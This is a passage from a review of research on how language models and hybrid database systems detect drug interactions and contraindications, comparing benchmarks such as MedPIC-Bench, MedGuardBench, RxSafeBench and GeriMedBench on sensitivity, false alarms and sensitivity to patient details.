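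Researchers can also test models on interactions that have apparently harmed someone. *TABIB* (Touchent and de la Clergerie) describes a 2025 study by Sicard and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on interactions from France's national pharmacovigilance database, which collects reports of suspected adverse reactions. The models had a sensitivity of 95% to 99%, but their specificity was only 36% to 68%. At that specificity, they would raise 14 to 28 false alarms for the patient with 43 harmless pairs.

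These results make it less likely that omissions in commercial databases cause most of the false alarms, but they don't rule it out. Doctors report only some of the harm they see, so a pair without a report may still be dangerous.

### Severity grades as a filter

A hospital could reduce the number of alerts by showing only the most severe. ChatGPT-5's severity grades were somewhat informative in the intensive-care study. Of its 87 X alerts, 30 (34%) matched a D or X interaction in UpToDate, compared with 50 of its 639 D alerts (8%). Showing only the X alerts would have cut the total from about seven per patient to less than one, but it would also have hidden 50 of the 80 correct alerts, including nine of the 21 about combinations that UpToDate grades X.

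Smaller models may not distinguish severity well. Touchent and de la Clergerie tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on drug pairs from the French medicines agency's interaction list, which has four severity grades. In one test, a patient already taking one drug asks whether it is safe to add the other. The researchers used two other language models to rate how cautious each answer was, from a plain reply to a refusal that sends the patient to a professional. The answers were about as cautious for mild interactions as for absolute contraindications. No model scored above 0.10, where 1 is the best score.

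Touchent and de la Clergerie found that confidence scores were just as unhelpful for filtering warnings in most of these models. They asked each model whether each pair interacted and how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Four of the seven models gave almost all their answers within a single band of confidence, so a hospital could not have used the scores to separate strong warnings from weak ones. MedGemma's confidence matched its accuracy best, but only because it answered "no" for 99% of pairs.

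Software can also show less important warnings without interrupting the doctor. De Vito and colleagues' HELIOT system does this for allergies and other past drug reactions. In 1,000 synthetic cases, it gave an interrupting alert in 45.5%, a quieter one in 14.9% and none in the rest. The researchers estimate that it would interrupt doctors half as often as a conventional system. They did not test it on drug interactions or with real patients, whose records are less tidy than synthetic cases.

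## Whether the warning changes with the patient

A warning about a real danger is a false alarm if the danger doesn't apply to the patient. *MedGuardBench* gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has poor kidney function or takes warfarin. Most drug safety rules depend on facts like these about the patient. The *AGS Beers Criteria 2023* (American Geriatrics Society, 2023) sorts risky drugs for older adults into five groups. Two cover drugs that most older adults should avoid or use with caution, and the other three depend on the patient's diseases, other drugs or kidney function.

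A model that warned everyone about ibuprofen would be right in every test case where the patient has poor kidney function. Researchers have to change that detail and ask again to find out whether the warning depends on kidney function. The warning should appear when the patient meets the rule's condition (activation) and disappear when the patient does not (deactivation).

### Pairs of patients who differ in one detail

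In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, MedPIC-Bench, and ran 28 models on it. They took the rules from the Beers Criteria, a similar list for children, and US and Australian information on drugs in pregnancy. Of the 467 multiple-choice questions, 284 describe a single fixed patient. The other 183 come from linked cases, where changing one detail changes the right answer. The models saw the two cases in each pair separately, and an answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right options.

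Mean accuracy fell from 63.6% on the fixed cases to 45.1% on the linked ones, and every model did worse. On the linked cases, the models averaged 57.7% when the patient's details activated a rule and 37.1% when they deactivated it.

| Model | Fixed cases | Linked cases | Activation | Deactivation | Both halves of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
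| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 44.8% | 63.4% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Mean of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Models did worse on linked cases than on fixed ones partly because the linked questions are harder. They did worse even on activation questions, where the rule applies as it does in the fixed cases. Comparing activation with deactivation questions is cleaner. In 67 matched pairs, models answered only the activation question correctly more than twice as often as they answered only the deactivation question correctly.

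The published percentages imply 71 activation questions and 68 deactivation questions, which leaves 44 linked questions of other kinds. As with deactivation, the models did poorly on these, averaging about 37%, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro got only half of them right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of three models that did at least as well on deactivation as on activation, and the other two were weak at both. But it answered both questions correctly in only 43 of the 89 pairs (48.3%). If it either fully understood each rule or didn't know it at all, it would get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, and its score on pairs would match its 69.9% on single questions. Its actual score is close to the 48.9% (0.699²) expected if success on one question had no bearing on success on the other.

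MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with additional medical training, scored about 22 points higher than the original on both activation and deactivation. A lower threshold for warning would have raised activation but reduced deactivation, so the medical training apparently improved the model's ability. The gap between the two scores was still about 43 points.

Newer models don't always do better. Deactivation accuracy rose from 27.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 77.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.2 scored 19 points lower than GPT-5.

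### A patient outside the rule

One MedPIC-Bench question describes a 73-year-old man whose back pain has not responded well enough to non-opioid painkillers. His creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is 52 mL/min, compared with roughly 100 or more in a healthy adult. The question asks which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The rule is to reduce immediate-release tramadol in older adults whose clearance is below 30 mL/min, so the right answer is "None of the above".

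Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the value of 52 and identified "None of the above" as correct. But it then wrote that patients with moderate kidney impairment need less tramadol, and gave tramadol as its final answer.

The concern behind that answer is reasonable. According to the review *Tramadol Extended-Release for the Management of Pain due to Osteoarthritis*, patients with a clearance of 79 mL/min already excrete less tramadol than healthy people. Excretion falls gradually as kidney function worsens, and the Beers Criteria set a cut-off where the decline calls for a lower dose. A model that has learned only that tramadol accumulates in kidney disease can't tell which side of the cut-off this man is on. A doctor who followed its advice might leave him in pain, though it probably wouldn't poison him.

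### Which details models use

Accuracy on the linked cases varied greatly with the type of information that changed:

| Information that decides whether the rule applies | Mean accuracy, 28 models |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy status | 84.5% |
| Kidney function or dose threshold | 51.5% |
| Age threshold | 46.8% |
| A second drug | 39.1% |
| Several clinical facts together | 37.7% |
| A disease or other condition | 30.0% |

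Models scored lowest on drug–condition conflicts and also did badly on interactions with a second drug. These are the conflicts most likely to involve another specialist. The results by department show a similar pattern. Proprietary models averaged 96% on linked questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, but 43% in cardiology and 41% in neurology.

The pregnancy questions presumably include patients who aren't pregnant. If so, an average of 84.5% means models correctly dropped the warning for many of those patients. Pregnancy is an unusually easy condition to apply because it is either present or absent, and drug information mentions it very often. Many other rules have a numerical cut-off or an exception for a particular use of the drug, which a model has to remember precisely.

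### Overlooking the detail or misjudging the rule

Hou and colleagues also examined the explanations models gave for wrong answers to deactivation questions. The models mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% of these explanations, but in 69.8% they still chose the same drugs as before. The researchers conclude that models recognise the relevant fact but do not base their answers on it.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in diagnosis. The two cases in each of its 5,383 pairs differ in a few findings that point to a different disease, and the test counts how often models keep the original diagnosis. GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings in just over a third of its errors. In the rest, it mentioned them but analysed them too little or explained them away.

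The 85.6% figure makes it unlikely that models overlook the detail. A model may instead have learned the right rule and failed to apply it, or it may have learned the wrong rule. For example, a model that has learned a cut-off of 60 mL/min for tramadol will mention the man's value of 52 and correctly apply its mistaken rule. Hou and colleagues describe errors of this sort, in which medical models widened a threshold or missed an exception. It would also help to know how often the models mentioned the detail when they answered correctly. If the rate was similar, mentioning the detail is weak evidence that a model used it.

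Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the rule in the prompt. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek R1 to find missing kidney-protecting drugs in 100 invented patients. The prompt gave laboratory cut-offs for two classes of drug, and the models detected 97% to 100% of the omissions in those classes. They also correctly found nothing missing in 88% to 100% of the 25 patients who needed no addition. This suggests that models apply a threshold well when the prompt states it, although finding an omitted drug is a different task from withdrawing a warning.

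The prompt was much vaguer about a third class, ACE inhibitors and related drugs. For 20 patients with almost no kidney function, the researchers' own rule was to start one, though the main kidney guideline doesn't cover this situation. Grok recommended it in 17 cases, GPT-5.4 in 11, and Gemini and DeepSeek in two each. GPT-5.4 recommended it for all 11 patients not on dialysis and none of the nine on dialysis. Whenever a model didn't recommend the drug, it gave a reason, so Yeh and colleagues treat the differences as policies rather than mistakes. Some apparent failures in MedPIC-Bench may also come from models applying a different cut-off, though its reference answers come from published recommendations.

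The format of the questions may also make deactivation look harder than it is. When a rule no longer applies, the right answer is often "None of the above", but a question such as "which of the following requires dose reduction" implies that one of them does. A model could choose that answer too rarely for reasons unrelated to medicine. Asking "Does this man need a lower dose of tramadol?" for both halves of a pair would remove this problem.

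### Removing or swapping the patient's profile

*MedGuardBench* (November 2026) tests how models respond when the whole patient profile changes. It contains 5,001 synthetic scenarios involving 87 common drugs. Each scenario pairs a prescription with a 20-field patient profile that includes age, allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The model decides whether the prescription is safe and which of 17 kinds of risk apply. Claude wrote the scenarios from Drugs.com and DrugBank entries, with instructions to make about half the safe cases look risky. Five medical students checked about a tenth of the scenarios.

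The researchers trained several open models on most of the scenarios and tested them on 729 others, involving 11 drugs that the training had left out. They then blanked out the profile or replaced it with another patient's. The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, were:

| Profile in the prompt | Sensitivity, untrained | False alarms, untrained | Sensitivity, trained | False alarms, trained |
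|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 75.2% | 10.0% | 98.4% | 24.6% |
| Blank | 81.3% | 18.9% | 99.7% | 57.4% |
| Another patient's | 69.8% | 47.1% | 95.0% | 64.0% |

Without a profile, the trained model still flagged nearly every unsafe prescription, but its false alarms more than doubled. It evidently used the profile mainly to identify safe prescriptions.

Swapping in another patient's profile lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 82.3% to 61.8%, so the profile did affect its answers. Leaving the profile blank lowered accuracy only to 81.2%, and the researchers conclude from this that untrained models make little use of patient profiles. But the prompt apparently still contained a short description of the case. One such description mentions a 72-year-old man who takes warfarin and aspirin, which is enough to identify the danger without the profile.

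The results with swapped profiles show only that the profile influences the verdict. The researchers scored them against the answers for the original patient, although a prescription that is unsafe for one patient may be safe for another. The prompt may also have described two different people.

A stricter comparison used six models that received no patient information in training or testing. They were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the same models trained with it.

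### Writing a check before the verdict

Training had up to two stages. In the first, models learned to imitate explanations by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which went through all 17 risks and named the patient detail behind each risk that applied. This taught them to catch unsafe prescriptions, but they often treated any abnormal detail as a danger.

The researchers then tried two separate refinements. One taught the model to write out a check before its verdict, stating what the doctor was prescribing and to whom, then the relevant facts about the drug, then how those facts applied to the patient. For each of the 17 risks, the model had to write the evidence before deciding whether the risk applied. The other refinement was reinforcement learning. The model generated eight answers to each case, and a formula scored them. The formula rewarded correct verdicts and correctly named risks,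 and gave its largest penalty for calling an unsafe prescription safe.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, along with two controls for the written check. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for the oral-surgery cases, calculated here from the published rates.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Sensitivity | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.2% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
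| First stage of training | 98.4% | 24.6% | 2.8 |
| First stage, then more of the same | 97.9% | 26.3% | 2.6 |
| First stage, with a check supplied in the prompt | 98.2% | 24.9% | 2.7 |
| First stage, then trained to write its own check | 97.1% | 17.1% | 2.8 |
| First stage, then reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 12.9% | 2.8 |

When the model wrote its own check, its false alarms fell from 86 to 60 among the 350 safe prescriptions. Neither extra training nor a ready-made check had this effect. The researchers attribute this to the model writing the check itself, although they can't rule out that the new answer format contributed.

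The check seems to have made this model less likely to warn, but no better at telling unsafe prescriptions from safe ones. Missed dangers rose from 6 to 11 among the 379 unsafe prescriptions, while false alarms fell by about five for each additional miss. That is a poor tradeoff if the missed dangers are serious. If only one prescription in ten were unsafe, the same rates would give about 50 fewer false alarms for each additional miss.

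The larger Qwen3-8B improved more clearly, with false alarms falling from 16.0% to 9.7% while sensitivity stayed at 97.4%. Reinforcement learning was less consistent across models, and raised false alarms from 15.4% to 40.1% in the small safety model ShieldGemma-2B.

### From synthetic patients to real ones

The improvements did not carry over to real patients. The test used 1,618 records from US adverse-reaction reports, a national health survey and a hospital database, all converted into the same format, with fixed rules to label each prescription safe or unsafe. The trained models wrongly flagged 71% to 98% of the safe prescriptions. The version of Qwen3-4B that writes its own check wrongly flagged 89% to 94%, compared with 38% to 59% for the untrained model. Its balanced accuracy was 51% to 53%, barely better than guessing, while the untrained model reached 66% to 72%.

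A prescription that breaks none of the rules may still be unsafe, so the researchers regard the false-alarm rates as upper limits. But both versions were scored against the same labels, so flaws in the labels don't explain why the trained one did worse. The researchers suspect that the simple synthetic profiles taught models to treat a detailed record as a sign of danger. Many of the 20 fields were also empty in the real records. The trained models were much better at naming the specific danger when there was one, but they typically named two or three risks per patient, most of which the rules had not identified.

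Synthetic cases also leave out much of what decides a real prescription, such as the patient's frailty and goals of care. MedPIC-Bench reduces each decision to a few options with one correct answer, whereas a doctor may ask an open question. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots in 2025 to recommend antibiotic doses for three patients with kidney failure. On average, 63% of the answers agreed with the researchers' reading of the literature. The doses also changed when the same person repeated a question. Across ChatGPT's three answers to a question, the highest daily dose was on average more than five times the lowest.

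This instability complicates paired tests, because a model's answer may change between the two halves by chance. Even on Yeh and colleagues' more structured task, the models gave the same findings in all three runs for only 60% to 89% of patients. Random variation would lower the share of pairs a model solves, but would not by itself make deactivation harder than activation. Repeating each half several times would show how much of a change in the answer comes from the patient's details.

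Open questions can also reveal errors in activation. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) gave four chatbots the medication lists of 100 real geriatric patients and asked whether any doses needed to change. For three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, answers tended to be worse and potentially more harmful when the patient's kidney function was worse. Those patients need more dose adjustments, so the chatbots had more opportunities to make mistakes. The chatbots dated from October 2024, and only eight of the patients had severely reduced kidney function.

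Most of these tests include the decisive fact in the prompt. In *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) withheld such facts in 76 cases and let models ask up to three questions before deciding. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 40% and 44% on revising their decisions, perhaps partly because they didn't ask the right questions.

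## Noticing a conflict that nobody asked about

In most tests so far, researchers told the model what to look for. Lee and colleagues listed a patient's drugs and asked GPT-5 about interactions, and Normand and colleagues prompted their model to check NHS records for interactions and contraindications. People rarely ask such a question when there is a conflict between specialties. The surgeon treating the woman with heart failure wants to know what will relieve a painful knee, and her ramipril and furosemide are two entries in a long medical history. If she asks a chatbot herself, she may not mention her heart failure.

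The request may not even be about choosing a treatment. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, gives the example of translating instructions to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is contraindicated when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so a faithful translation passes on a dangerous instruction.

Models can miss a conflict even when the question names the other disease. In *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two early-2024 versions of ChatGPT for the top ten drugs for a heart or circulation problem in a patient with one other illness. Cardiologists approved 85% of GPT-3.5's suggestions and 87% of GPT-4's, but GPT-4 suggested contraindicated drugs more often. For a patient with asthma and a past heart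 attack, it recommended carvedilol, a beta-blocker that can narrow the airways. Asking for ten drugs probably led to more contraindicated suggestions, since some of these patients may not have ten suitable options.

### Consultations with a tempting wrong answer

For *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected drug information from medical websites and had a language model write consultations between doctors and patients. Each consultation was built around one drug and included one reason why the patient should not take it. The model under test reads the consultation and picks the most appropriate of three drugs. One is the drug the consultation was built around, which treats the symptoms but is unsafe for this patient. Another treats the same illness without that danger and is the correct answer. The third is unrelated to the symptoms.

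The test has 2,443 consultations, 1,063 with a contraindication and 1,380 with an interaction.

| Model | Contraindications correct | Interactions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.2% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | 42.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 37.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.0% | 23.7% |
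| Mean | 44.2% | 28.2% |

On interactions, only DeepSeek-R1 scored above the 33% expected from random guessing. With 1,380 questions, chance can't explain why the other seven models fell short.

A model can score below chance if it knows some medicine but overlooks the danger. Suppose it always rules out the unrelated drug. Let n be the share of consultations in which it notices the danger and picks the safe drug, and let a be the share of the remaining consultations in which it picks the unsafe one. Then:

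accuracy = n + (1 − n)(1 − a)

A model that knew what each drug treats, but never noticed a conflict and had no preference between the two effective drugs, would score 50%. This is a better baseline than 33%, and the mean score on contraindications is below it too. But models probably prefer the unsafe drug, because the symptoms in the consultation were written to fit it. If a model noticed the danger in 10% of consultations and chose the unsafe drug in 80% of the rest, it would score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, the mean score for interactions.

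Zhao and colleagues don't report how often models picked each wrong option, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. They also don't say whether they shuffled the options. In their instructions for checking the cases, they call the unsafe drug "Drug A". If the test also listed that drug first, a tendency to choose the first option would have lowered the scores.

### Whether the safe answer is safe

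The answer key may also contain errors. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if its database entry did not list the particular danger in the consultation. Suppose a patient takes warfarin and the unsafe option is ibuprofen. If the website's page on naproxen didn't mention warfarin, naproxen could be counted as safe, although it carries the same risk of bleeding. The rule also doesn't check the drug against anything else the patient mentions.

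Other errors could push scores below chance. The published design does not separate serious interactions from trivial ones. When an interaction is trivial, a good doctor might choose the "unsafe" drug because it suits the symptoms best, and be marked wrong. GPT-4 rated the cases for quality, including whether the safe drug was actually safe, but the paper mentions no review by doctors or pharmacists.

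Every consultation in the test also contains a danger, so the test can't measure false alarms. A model that always avoided the most obvious drug would score very well, even though it would be a poor prescriber.

Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that models do worst when a risk is implied instead of stated, but they did not score the two kinds of risk separately and appear to infer this from the lower scores on interactions. Huang and colleagues asked five chatbots to list everything wrong with a prescription, and these also did worse on interactions, finding 47% of them on average, compared with 68% of the contraindications.

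RxSafeBench can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, because nobody asked them directly about the same drugs. GPT-4's 30% is well below the rate in Al-Ashwal and colleagues' 2023 study, where ChatGPT-4 detected at least three-quarters of significant interactions when asked about each pair. The two studies used different drugs and scoring, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much asking directly helps.

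### Newer models and a familiar interaction

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the best model in the table, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including several from late 2025, in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had language models play patient and doctor, and used other models to find the doctor's mistakes. They then turned each mistake into a short message in which a patient describes a problem and mentions the relevant details without requesting a specific treatment. Medical experts checked a subset of the messages, including 24 about drug–drug interactions.

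GPT-5 handled 14 of the 24 messages correctly (58%) and GPT-5.2 handled nine (38%). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled eight each (33%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Large handled two each (8%). The researchers kept a message only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already got it wrong, so these figures don't show how often models miss interactions in ordinary use. A language model also did the final scoring.

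The individual items are more informative than the totals. Four of them concern the risk of bleeding when a patient takes an NSAID with an SSRI, the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline. The paper lists item-by-item results for six models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, and only one of their 24 answers to these four items passed. This interaction is well known, so the failures are unlikely to come from missing knowledge. In the paper's example, the patient describes years of anxiety and mentions taking ibuprofen, an NSAID, for general aches. The model has to identify an SSRI as a likely treatment and then connect it with the ibuprofen.

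Some of these failures may be harmless. If a model suggested talking therapy and no drug, there would be no interaction to warn about, but the scoring might still count the missing warning as a mistake. Also, at least one of the original mistakes was prompted. The patient in the example had asked the simulated doctor to make sure there were no bad interactions, and the doctor replied that there were no major ones.

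Models repeated mistakes about contraindications more often than most other mistakes. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 66% of the 791 contraindication mistakes, compared with 48% of all 7,010 mistakes. When both models avoided a mistake, the researchers could make the message harder and try again, so these percentages are higher than a single attempt would give.

### Adding the question automatically

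If models can identify conflicts that they don't mention unless asked, software could run the safety check automatically. The system in *MDIA* checks the drugs against the patient's condition before it writes anything, using a short table of conflicts such as loperamide with fever and ACE inhibitors with pregnancy. It can then add a warning to the translation. A short table covers only the conflicts its writers thought of, but a general instruction to look for any conflict could cause false alarms like those ChatGPT-5 raised in Ceylan and colleagues' intensive-care study.

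A fair test of such an instruction would use the same consultations with and without it, and include patients for whom the obvious drug is fine. Researchers could then see whether the instruction helps the model find conflicts or only makes it warn more often.

### When the decisive fact is missing

A model can ask for facts that the user leaves out. GeriMedBench, the test by Wang and colleagues, lets models ask up to three questions. Its 76 cases are based on Korean and Japanese guidance on medicines for older people. Each case gives the model a treatment goal, a list of candidate drugs and part of the patient's history. A simulated patient holds the remaining facts and reveals one only when the model asks for it. The model then has to say which drug to use, which to avoid, what to monitor and what the alternatives are.

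Wang and colleagues also built a system for this task, called ATLAS. It represents guidelines as a network of links between drugs, diseases and risks, and treats anything the patient has not mentioned as unknown, not absent. It then works as follows:

1. It finds the links that depend on unknown facts and could change the treatment.
2. It asks about the most severe of these risks first. If two are equally severe, it asks about the one that affects more decisions.
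3. It updates the network with the answer and revises only the decisions that depend on it.
4. It stops when no remaining question could change the plan, or when it has used up its three questions.

In one case, a 79-year-old needs a painkiller, and the options include aspirin and other NSAIDs. ATLAS's first question, about kidney function, reveals a kidney risk, and its second, about stomach problems, reveals a condition that makes ulcers and bleeding more likely. It rules out the NSAIDs and recommends paracetamol. Its third question, about heart failure, doesn't change the recommendation.

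An answer is fully correct only if every part of the plan is right and follows from the facts the model has learned. "Revision accuracy" measures whether the new facts led to the required changes.

| System | Fully correct, of 76 | Revision accuracy | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 18 (23.7%) | 44.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 (7.9%) | 43.2% | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with retrieval | 5 (6.6%) | 42.1% | 3 |
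| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 (5.3%) | 40.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 (3.9%) | 43.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 2 (2.6%) | 40.6% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 2 (2.6%) | 38.6% | 10 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0 (0%) | 35.4% | 0 |

Despite their low scores in the first column, GPT-5 and Claude made no unsafe recommendations. Most of their failures must have been omissions or smaller errors, such as a missing precaution.

ATLAS was hardly better than Qwen3-30B at revising its decisions, so its advantage lies mostly in producing a complete plan. It also had the guidelines in structured form, and the correct answers came from guidelines too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of this access from that of the rest of the design. ATLAS also isn't evidence of what language models can do, because it follows fixed rules and calls no external language model when it runs.

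ATLAS scored 73.9% for uncovering hidden safety facts, well above its score of 44.2% for revising decisions. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many of its errors came after it had learned the relevant fact. The paper doesn't give the other systems' scores for uncovering facts, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 asked the wrong questions or misused the answers.

An automated evaluator produced all these scores. As a check, three clinicians compared ATLAS with Gemini on 40 cases, half of them from GeriMedBench, without knowing which system had written which plan. They preferred ATLAS in 28 cases and Gemini in five. On the GeriMedBench cases, however, they rated ATLAS and Gemini similarly for correctness, at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5. They also judged one ATLAS plan potentially unsafe, although the evaluator had found no unsafe ATLAS plans in either benchmark the cases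 came from.

### Separating knowing, noticing and asking

Wang and colleagues ran a second test, based mostly on US and European guidelines, in which the models received the whole patient profile from the start. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini identified 98% to 99% of the drugs to avoid, and 32% to 38% of their plans were fully correct. In the test with hidden facts, 3% to 8% were fully correct. The two tests also used different cases and guidelines, so the hidden facts may not explain all of the difference.

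Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, made a cleaner comparison for diagnosis by using the same patients throughout and either giving the models the patient's history at the start or making them ask for it. Having to ask lowered accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points. A similar experiment on drug conflicts could present each case in three ways. Asking directly about the conflict would test whether the model knows of it, mentioning the decisive fact in passing would test whether the model notices the conflict, and leaving that fact out would test whether the model asks for it.

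Even GeriMedBench's instructions give the models a hint by inviting "one safety-critical question" at a time. A patient who asks a chatbot about a sore knee gives no such instruction, and the chatbot may answer without asking such a question first.

### Names, order, repetition and pushback

Small changes in how a user asks a question could also affect whether a warning appears. In Riyazat and colleagues' study, the order of the drugs strongly affected the output of one specially trained model, though this may not hold for leading chatbots. Blotske and colleagues shuffled the answer options to stop position from affecting their results, but did not report how large the effect was.

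Repeating the same question can change the answer too. Blotske and colleagues asked three older models each question nine times. For judging whether a severity letter was correct, they report a "self-consistency" of 31% to 43%, which they define as the share of runs with the right answer. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the reported figure may measure something stricter, such as how often all nine runs were right.

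Huang and colleagues repeated their prescription reviews after 24 hours. The number of problems each chatbot found per prescription was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between the two rounds. But for Doubao and Qwen, the two least stable chatbots, interactions were among the problems most likely to be caught in one round and missed in the other. Both were much more consistent on simple matters such as whether a drug should be a tablet or an injection.

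Recommendations also vary when the same question is repeated. Over ten repeats of a question from Hao and colleagues, GPT-4 named an average of 15 different drugs and GPT-3.5 named 12. A perfectly consistent model would have named the same ten each time. A contraindicated drug may therefore appear in one answer and not in the next, and a doctor who asks once won't know whether the answer includes one.

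There appears to be no controlled study of whether interaction warnings change when a brand name replaces a generic one. Drug names can cause problems even in conventional databases, as the mismatched entries for metoprolol showed.

How models respond when users push back on interaction warnings also seems untested, although it matters when several specialists are involved. For example, a patient warned about naproxen might reply that her surgeon has already approved it. A useful experiment would include both correct and false warnings, because a model is right to withdraw a false warning after an objection.

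## What databases and specialised systems add

Language models miss interactions and sometimes report ones that don't exist. A database avoids both errors, but it can't interpret free text such as a doctor's letter. Several teams have therefore combined the two, using the model to process the text and the database to supply the interaction data.

### From a clinic letter to a warning

Suppose a letter says that a patient is "on Aldactone for heart failure, GP started Septrin for UTI". Aldactone is a brand of spironolactone, and Septrin contains trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. Models missed this potassium-raising pair in Blotske and colleagues' tests. A combined system would handle the letter in five steps:

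| Step | In the example | Failure it removes | Failure it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract drugs and conditions | Aldactone, Septrin, heart failure, urinary infection | Nobody typed the drug into the checker | The model overlooks a drug, or includes one the patient has stopped |
| 2. Normalise the names | Spironolactone, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | A brand name hides a known interaction | The software matches a name to the wrong drug |
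| 3. Look up the combinations | An entry on high potassium | The model forgets or invents an interaction | The database lacks the pair, or the search doesn't find it |
| 4. Filter by patient details | Kidney function, latest potassium result | The warning doesn't apply to this patient | The filter removes a warning that does apply |
| 5. Write the warning | Use another antibiotic, or check potassium | The doctor sees only a letter grade | The text exaggerates the danger or gives bad advice |

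Misses accumulate from step to step. The system can find a pair only if the first two steps capture both drugs. If they capture each drug 95% of the time, independently of the other, they capture both in 0.95² ≈ 90% of pairs. If the database lists 93% of serious interactions and the filter wrongly removes 5% of the warnings, overall sensitivity is 0.95² × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 80%. In a ten-drug regimen, overlooking one drug leaves nine of the 45 pairs unchecked. The doctor won't notice unless the system shows which drugs it checked.

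Gaps in a database can have mundane causes. In *DART*, Barone, Laudante and colleagues (2025) built an interaction checker from official Italian product summaries. They started with 21,502 drugs and had to discard a quarter of the documents, often because text was missing or the software had misread it. Unless a checker reports such gaps, users can't distinguish a drug whose document is missing from a safe one.

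The source a system retrieves from may also be less reliable than a database. *DrugRAG* (2025) found open resources such as DrugBank insufficient for broad pharmacy questions, so it retrieved its evidence through Medical Chat, which itself uses a language model.

### The Korean contraindication system

Bang and colleagues connected GPT-4o-mini to entries from South Korea's Drug Utilization Review database. For each question, their system searches for entries that resemble it in meaning and entries that share its words, ranks the results, and adds the highest-ranked ones to the prompt.

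The test used 100 questions each on pregnancy, children and drug pairs. Half of each set concerned contraindications from the database, and half concerned drugs or pairs that licensed pharmacists had confirmed were not contraindicated. The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 87% for pregnancy, 94% for children and 89% for drug pairs, but its tables give 94%, 92% and 79%. The counts of individual answers support the tables.

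Accuracy alone hides what the database changed. The published accuracy and F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini without the database are enough to work out its hits and false alarms:

| Questions | Found without database, of 50 | False alarms without, of 50 | Found with database, of 50 | False alarms with, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 50 | 48 | 45 | 1 |
| Children | 50 | 50 | 44 | 2 |
| Drug pairs | 49 or 50 | 48 or 49 | 29 | 0 to 2 |

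On its own, GPT-4o-mini called almost everything contraindicated. Adding the database removed nearly all the false alarms, but the system then detected fewer real conflicts. For drug pairs, sensitivity fell from nearly 100% to 58%.

All 21 missed pairs were in the database, so a conventional checker that looked up the two names would have found them. Bang and colleagues attribute the misses to the retrieval step, which works poorly for questions about more than one drug. The search has to return the one entry that names both drugs, and entries that name only one of them probably displace it from the results.

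All 117 warnings that the system based on a retrieved entry were correct. But the database holds only contraindications, so the system treats an empty search result as a sign of safety. A better design would use the model to identify the two drugs and then look up that exact pair.

### Web search and product summaries

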